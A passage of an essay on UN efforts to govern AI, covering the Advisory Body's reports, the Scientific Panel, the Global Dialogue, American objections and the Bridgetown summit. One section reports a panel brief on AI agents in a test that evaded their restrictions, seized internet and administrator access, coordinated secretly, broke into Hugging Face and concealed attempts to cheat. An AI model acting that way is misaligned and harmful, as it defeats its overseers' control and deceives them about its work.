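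Principle 5, on human rights law, is another surprising omission from a speech that accused companies of disregarding human rights.

### Two critics of the interim report

Kaye, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, was the UN's independent expert on freedom of expression from 2014 to 2020. He was broadly sympathetic to the report and agreed that a few companies and states have too much power. His main complaint, published in February 2024, was that making every country's rules "interoperable", or able to work together, did not fit that problem. A legislature may have good reasons to approach data protection differently from its neighbours, and uniform rules most clearly benefit multinational companies that would like to comply only once.

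That last point is only partly right. A company with thousands of lawyers can cope with 190 sets of rules much better than a start-up, so a patchwork may protect the largest firms. Small countries may also have more influence over those firms when they act together. Whether common rules weaken or entrench the powerful depends largely on how strict the rules are, and the advisers had said little about that.

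Kaye also found it "puzzling" that they had not considered competition law, the most familiar legal tool against concentrated private power. The omission looks worse because Google was on trial in Washington for illegally monopolising internet search while Manyika was co-chairing the work. Nothing shows that he or anyone else kept the subject out, and the UN panel may have passed over it because competition law is mostly a national matter. Even if the omission was innocent, the conflict of interest makes it look suspicious, which is part of the harm such conflicts do.

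Kaye's third criticism was that the report never mentioned the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, which had already done significant work on AI. The advisers did refer to another part of the UN's human rights system, the Universal Periodic Review, in which states examine each other's human rights records. Kaye wanted the High Commissioner's office to have a central role and noted that it was among the UN's most poorly funded institutions.

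In *Governing AI for Humanity*, the trade economist Hildegunn Kyvik Nordås (2024) called it "premature" to state as a fact that AI's benefits were going mainly to a handful of states, companies and individuals, because early studies had found that AI at work helped the least experienced and least skilled workers most. Inventing a general-purpose technology may be very expensive, she argued, but the gains spread once it is built into everyday software. Her point about benefits is fair, but it doesn't answer Kaye's concern, because millions of people can gain from a technology that three or four companies control.

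Nordås agreed with Kaye that the advisers had not explained interoperability, which she said "seems to be the solution whenever countries cannot agree". She preferred to leave AI to existing UN agencies, with the World Intellectual Property Organization handling copyright, for example. This was partly because she thought artificial general intelligence, which she defined as systems able to teach themselves and perform tasks beyond their original training, was "most likely decades away". That forecast looks much less plausible now, which weakens the case for waiting, but her question about which problems need a new institution is still a good one.

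### The final report

The Advisory Body received more than 250 written submissions, one of which was the basis of Nordås's article, and published its final report in September 2024. It made seven recommendations:

1. an independent scientific panel that would report every year
2. a twice-yearly policy dialogue among governments, companies and civil society
3. an exchange where standards bodies could compare definitions and find gaps
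4. a network of centres to train officials and researchers
5. a global fund to help countries that cannot afford computing power, data or training
6. a framework for governing the data used to train AI
7. a small AI office in the UN Secretariat

The UN AI Advisory Body partly met Kaye's request on human rights. It had previously not mentioned the High Commissioner's office, but now named it twice, in a footnote on what each agency could contribute and as a possible source of staff for the AI office. It did not give the High Commissioner's office the central role he had asked for.

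The advisers wrote more bluntly about power than before, stating that the concentration of decision-making in the AI industry "cannot be justified". But none of their seven recommendations uses competition law. They proposed sharing resources instead. None of the world's top 100 computing clusters able to train large AI models was in a developing country, but the advisers thought it "unrealistic to promise access" to machines that even the richest countries and companies struggled to obtain. A fund on this scale could help a university in Nairobi adapt an existing model to local needs, but it would do little to reduce the power of the company that made the model.

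The report also gave a better reason for compatible rules, which was to prevent "regulatory races to the bottom", in which countries compete for investment by weakening their protections. That answers Kaye fairly well on safety, but less well on data protection, where countries' rules often differ because their citizens want different things.

Some of Nordås's points also appear in the final report. The interim report had stated that AI's benefits "are accruing largely" to a few. The final report instead predicted that digital divides "could limit" them to a few, which is easier to defend. The advisers also suggested that an existing UN commission on trade law could start work on the data framework, and that the AI office should draw on existing agencies wherever possible, though they still wanted several new bodies.

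The advisers considered the kind of agency that Guterres had favoured in 2023 but decided against recommending one "currently", citing the practical difficulty of building large international institutions. In March 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, had already observed that the search for a single global institution was fading, because the problems were too varied and the geopolitics too difficult. The advisers thought verification, enforcement and emergency response would have to wait until the risks became more acute. In the meantime, they proposed that states use the policy dialogue to voluntarily tell each other about AI incidents too serious for their own agencies to handle.

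## What became of his requests

Guterres asked his Davos audience for a central UN role in convening talks on AI, cooperation between governments and companies on managing its risks, and wider access to the technology for developing economies. By December 2026 the UN had a scientific panel and a regular meeting on AI. Governments and companies had done most of their joint work on risk outside the UN, and the fund that Guterres wanted for poorer countries was still a proposal.

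### The Compact and the Global Dialogue

Eight months after the speech, member states granted much of the convening role Guterres had requested. At a summit in New York on 22 September 2024, they adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement in which they promised to create an expert panel on AI and a regular discussion among governments. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the panel the "direct product" of a recommendation by the Advisory Body. If so, the body's interim report probably mattered more than its final one, which came out only three days before states adopted the Compact.

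Settling the details took another eleven months. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, creating the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the developing countries, said they had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations but still insisted on help building their own capacity.

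The Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They review existing research on non-military AI and report once a year. They cannot set rules, inspect companies or demand their records. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. They have declined to recommend policies because they think that would politicise the evidence, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank.

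The Global Dialogue is a meeting of up to two days a year, open to every member state and to companies, researchers and campaigners. Its subjects include safety, human rights, open-source AI and how different countries' rules fit together, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*. Delegates do not negotiate a treaty, and the co-chairs sum up the discussion in their own words. Tanner and colleagues report that the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out that a new Secretary-General could neglect the Dialogue but could not abolish it, because the General Assembly created it.

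Delegations from 163 countries came to the first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the co-chairs' summary as reported in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Guterres had told the opening session that "193 nations" were taking part, 30 more than the summary counts. The summary also lists over 60 ministers and more than 3,000 participants. Other estimates of total attendance range from 2,200, in Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), to more than 4,200, in EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026).

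Guterres later said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never joined any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica. This is probably not literally true, since every UN member could take part in negotiating the Compact. But it is consistent with the Advisory Body's count of countries outside the main AI initiatives, and it is the best evidence that the UN brought together people whom nobody else had.

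The co-chairs saw agreement on four broad points: AI holds promise for development, divides between countries persist, human rights and especially children need protection, and no single government or company can govern AI alone. On the last point, UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that they called the UN a "distinctive convening platform", whereas Guterres had asked for a "central" one. Participants also had different priorities. In more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

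### The Scientific Panel's first reports

The Assembly appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 states did not vote. The members first met in person in Madrid in April and published a preliminary report on 1 July.

The Advisory Body had estimated that such a panel would take 6 to 12 months to establish, or until the end of 2024 at the latest. The report appeared 30 months after that estimate. Diplomacy caused most of the delay. States took 20 months to agree on the panel's terms and almost six more to appoint its members, who then wrote the report in less than five. Governments moved faster outside the UN. The countries that met at Bletchley in November 2023 commissioned a similar review, also chaired by Bengio, and its interim findings appeared in May 2024.

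According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel's members warned that governments need evidence to govern AI, but that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. Bengio added that science cannot guarantee that more capable systems will not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". This is closer to Guterres's language at Davos than anything in the interim report. The members also counted over 40 types of governance instrument worldwide, most of them voluntary and run by companies.

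The panel estimated that the length of software task an AI agent can complete was doubling every four to seven months. But by November METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). An annual report cannot keep up with changes this fast, so the panel also publishes shorter briefs.

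The first brief, released on 21 September 2026, dealt with an incident at OpenAI. Between May and July, AI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test got around its restrictions and broke into Hugging Face. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) summarises what the panel found:

- Around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, using an internal software tool that nobody had designed for communication between them.
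- They gained internet and administrator access without permission, and their activity spread to an OpenAI research cluster.
- They concealed attempts to cheat on the test, and some chose to "sacrifice" themselves for the benefit of the group.

Bengio said researchers had long thought that losing control of an AI would take a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. He said all three had now come together outside a laboratory. The panel attributed this partly to people overlooking basic cybersecurity, which can be fixed. Its members were more worried that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing, because safeguards may fail against agents that understand them. They reviewed incident reporting and independent scrutiny in aviation and medicine, industries Guterres often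 cites, but one member, Qinghua Lu, said such practices "may not be enough" for more capable agents.

### Risk management outside the UN

Some governments were already working with companies on managing risk when Guterres asked them to, and the steps taken after his speech don't seem to have started with him either. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, a year before the speech. In May 2024, at the Seoul summit that followed Bletchley, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for handling the most severe risks of their models. That July, Apple became the sixteenth company to sign the White House's voluntary commitments, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

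The European Union went furthest in turning such promises into law. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and companies helped draft a code of practice that explains how. But Tanner and colleagues note that the EU also postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI by 16 months.

In the United States, President Trump chose voluntary arrangements. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, and rules out compulsory licensing. The order does not mention testing, although a separate government centre has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. In September a group of advocacy organisations complained in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*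 (2026) that the details of the new framework were confidential, and asked Trump to publish them. Other governments cannot copy or check the framework without seeing it, though secrecy may make sense for some security findings.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord at the White House. It calls for internal controls and monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The accord has no legal force, as Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, though Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) mentions possible later federal legislation. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) names the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They have until 31 December to form safety teams and hire auditors,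 and minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

This is very nearly what Guterres asked for at Davos. Outside auditors are also an improvement on the promises of 2023. But the accord is voluntary, so it lasts only as long as its signatories want it to, and only one government oversees it, although people everywhere use the companies' products.

### The call from Bridgetown

On 23 November 2026, at the summit he hosted with Prime Minister Mia Mottley in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres asked for the coordination between countries that his Davos request had lacked. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) quotes him asking states "to develop within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, backed by "independent and credible oversight". The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches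 to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot do these things alone. Speaking to reporters at the close, he also asked states to "begin discussions" on the framework, which is much easier than developing it within a year.

His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had played down the idea three days earlier. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", he said in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), describing it instead as something countries could use to build their own safety institutions. Such a template would be useful to a government that cannot test a model itself. It is less clear how it would provide independent oversight of advanced models, because an overseer needs access to them, and the companies that own them are mostly American and Chinese.

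Two leaders at the summit suggested using access to customers as leverage. Mottley wanted governments to have a "kill switch" to cut off a model in an emergency, and said this should be "a condition of the sale". French President Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security before they could enter a market. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. The European Union is large enough to insist on such conditions, but Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, would have to act with many other countries.

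Gill said that 32 states and the European Commission had signed a call by Norway and Finland for control of the most advanced models. But the Bridgetown summit produced no negotiated text, and an AFP report carried by The Express Tribune described international regulation as "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete. Guterres will also have left office long before the year is up, and states had not yet chosen his successor when he spoke.

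### Access and computing power

Most countries are far from having equal access to AI. According to the Scientific Panel's first report, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries. Those countries can rent time on the machines or pay to use the models that run on them, but they depend on the owners and the owners' governments. Tanner and colleagues report that after the US government delayed the release of Fable 5, an Anthropic model, many countries in Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on technology supply chains, wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American models.

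Safety is unequal too. Citing the World Bank, Gill said that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six. AI models also perform worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, so a test in English may miss problems that affect users in Bridgetown or Nairobi.

So far the UN has mostly built an organisation without much money. In July 2026 Guterres told the Geneva meeting that more than 20 states had nominated centres for a network to share training and expertise. By November the network had 27 centres in five regions, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). Guterres has also proposed a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. In February, at a summit in New Delhi, he set its target at $3 billion. He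 said in Geneva that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars the previous year, so the whole fund would equal about 0.6% of that amount. He called public investment in developing countries' AI capacity "a rounding error" beside the private figure. No government or company appears to have paid into the fund yet.

Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the Bridgetown summit's Call to Action also urged governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in the Global South, and that participants proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI systems. Pooling would let small countries make fuller use of these expensive chips, but someone would still have to buy them and supply the electricity.

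Some sharing is happening without the UN. Chatham House mentions a Brazilian plan that supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners, and an African "AI factory" that develops models in local languages and charges in local currencies. China has probably done more by releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Experts at the Brookings meeting thought these releases had delivered more than China's diplomatic commitments. A university can use a downloaded model immediately, but the Scientific Panel's members argued that the AI divide is also about who can influence how the technology develops, and downloading a finished model does little to change that.

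### The American objection and the replies

The strongest opposition to a UN role came from the United States, which had most of the computing power. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that too many international bodies, including the UN, had promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, or had let Chinese companies shape standards for surveillance. That September, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

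The United States had nevertheless let resolution 79/325 pass without a vote in August, and demanded one only when the General Assembly came to appoint the panel. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* quotes the American representative calling the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said that the UN should stick to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition in this century.

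There is a serious argument against having the UN set rules for AI. Rules made by 193 governments tend to be slow and vague, and some of those governments want to use AI for censorship and surveillance. A country that leads in a technology also has reason to resist rules written largely by countries that do not build it. American voters can remove a president whose AI policy they dislike, but they have no similar power over the General Assembly.

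The objection misdescribed the panel and the Dialogue, though, because neither can regulate anything. It is more plausible as a prediction. Nine months after the vote, Guterres was asking for independent oversight of advanced models, and a government that had feared the two bodies were first steps towards control could cite his request as evidence. The claim about the UN's mandate is weaker, because the UN Charter includes cooperation on economic and social problems among the organisation's purposes, and UN agencies have long handled technical matters such as civil aviation and radio frequencies.

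Trump has gone beyond questions of mandate, calling the threat that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX" in September 2026, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the safety accord he signed the same month, unless the accord was meant for more ordinary dangers. American officials have also kept attending the meetings. A White House adviser spoke in Geneva about AI adoption and economic growth, and the US planned to send a senior diplomat to Bridgetown.

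European governments responded mainly by arguing that AI policy needed better evidence. In the European Union's Geneva statement, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), Roberto Viola of the European Commission said that political debate on AI was "outpacing the empirical one" and that governments were making decisions on the basis of projections, advocacy and competitive pressure. An independent panel could give them a common set of facts without telling them what to do. This answers the fear of regulation fairly well, but only if the panel is independent. Ukraine supported creating the panel but abstained on its membership because it believed Russia's nominee had close ties to Russian state institutions, including a state-owned bank. Britain asked the members to publish their rules for using evidence and settling disagreements.

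Developing countries replied that they would have to live with AI whoever governed it. Uruguay's representative, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the UN's main bloc of developing countries, regretted the vote and called for their "fair inclusion" in shaping the rules. Spain's delegate said that AI creates an interdependence that no state can govern by itself. These are good reasons to hold a meeting at which every country can speak, but they do not show that such a meeting can make competent decisions about advanced AI, which the United States had also questioned.

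China supported the panel and urged it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", but it has also been building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to establish it at China's World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, and it will probably have its headquarters in the city. Guterres spoke at the opening of the conference and said that AI must be "shaped by all of humanity", according to UN News' *Guterres* (2026). No Western country and few African ones joined the organization, and some of the experts at the Brookings meeting thought it was mostly for show. They also worried that it and Pax Silica would together divide AI governance into two camps.
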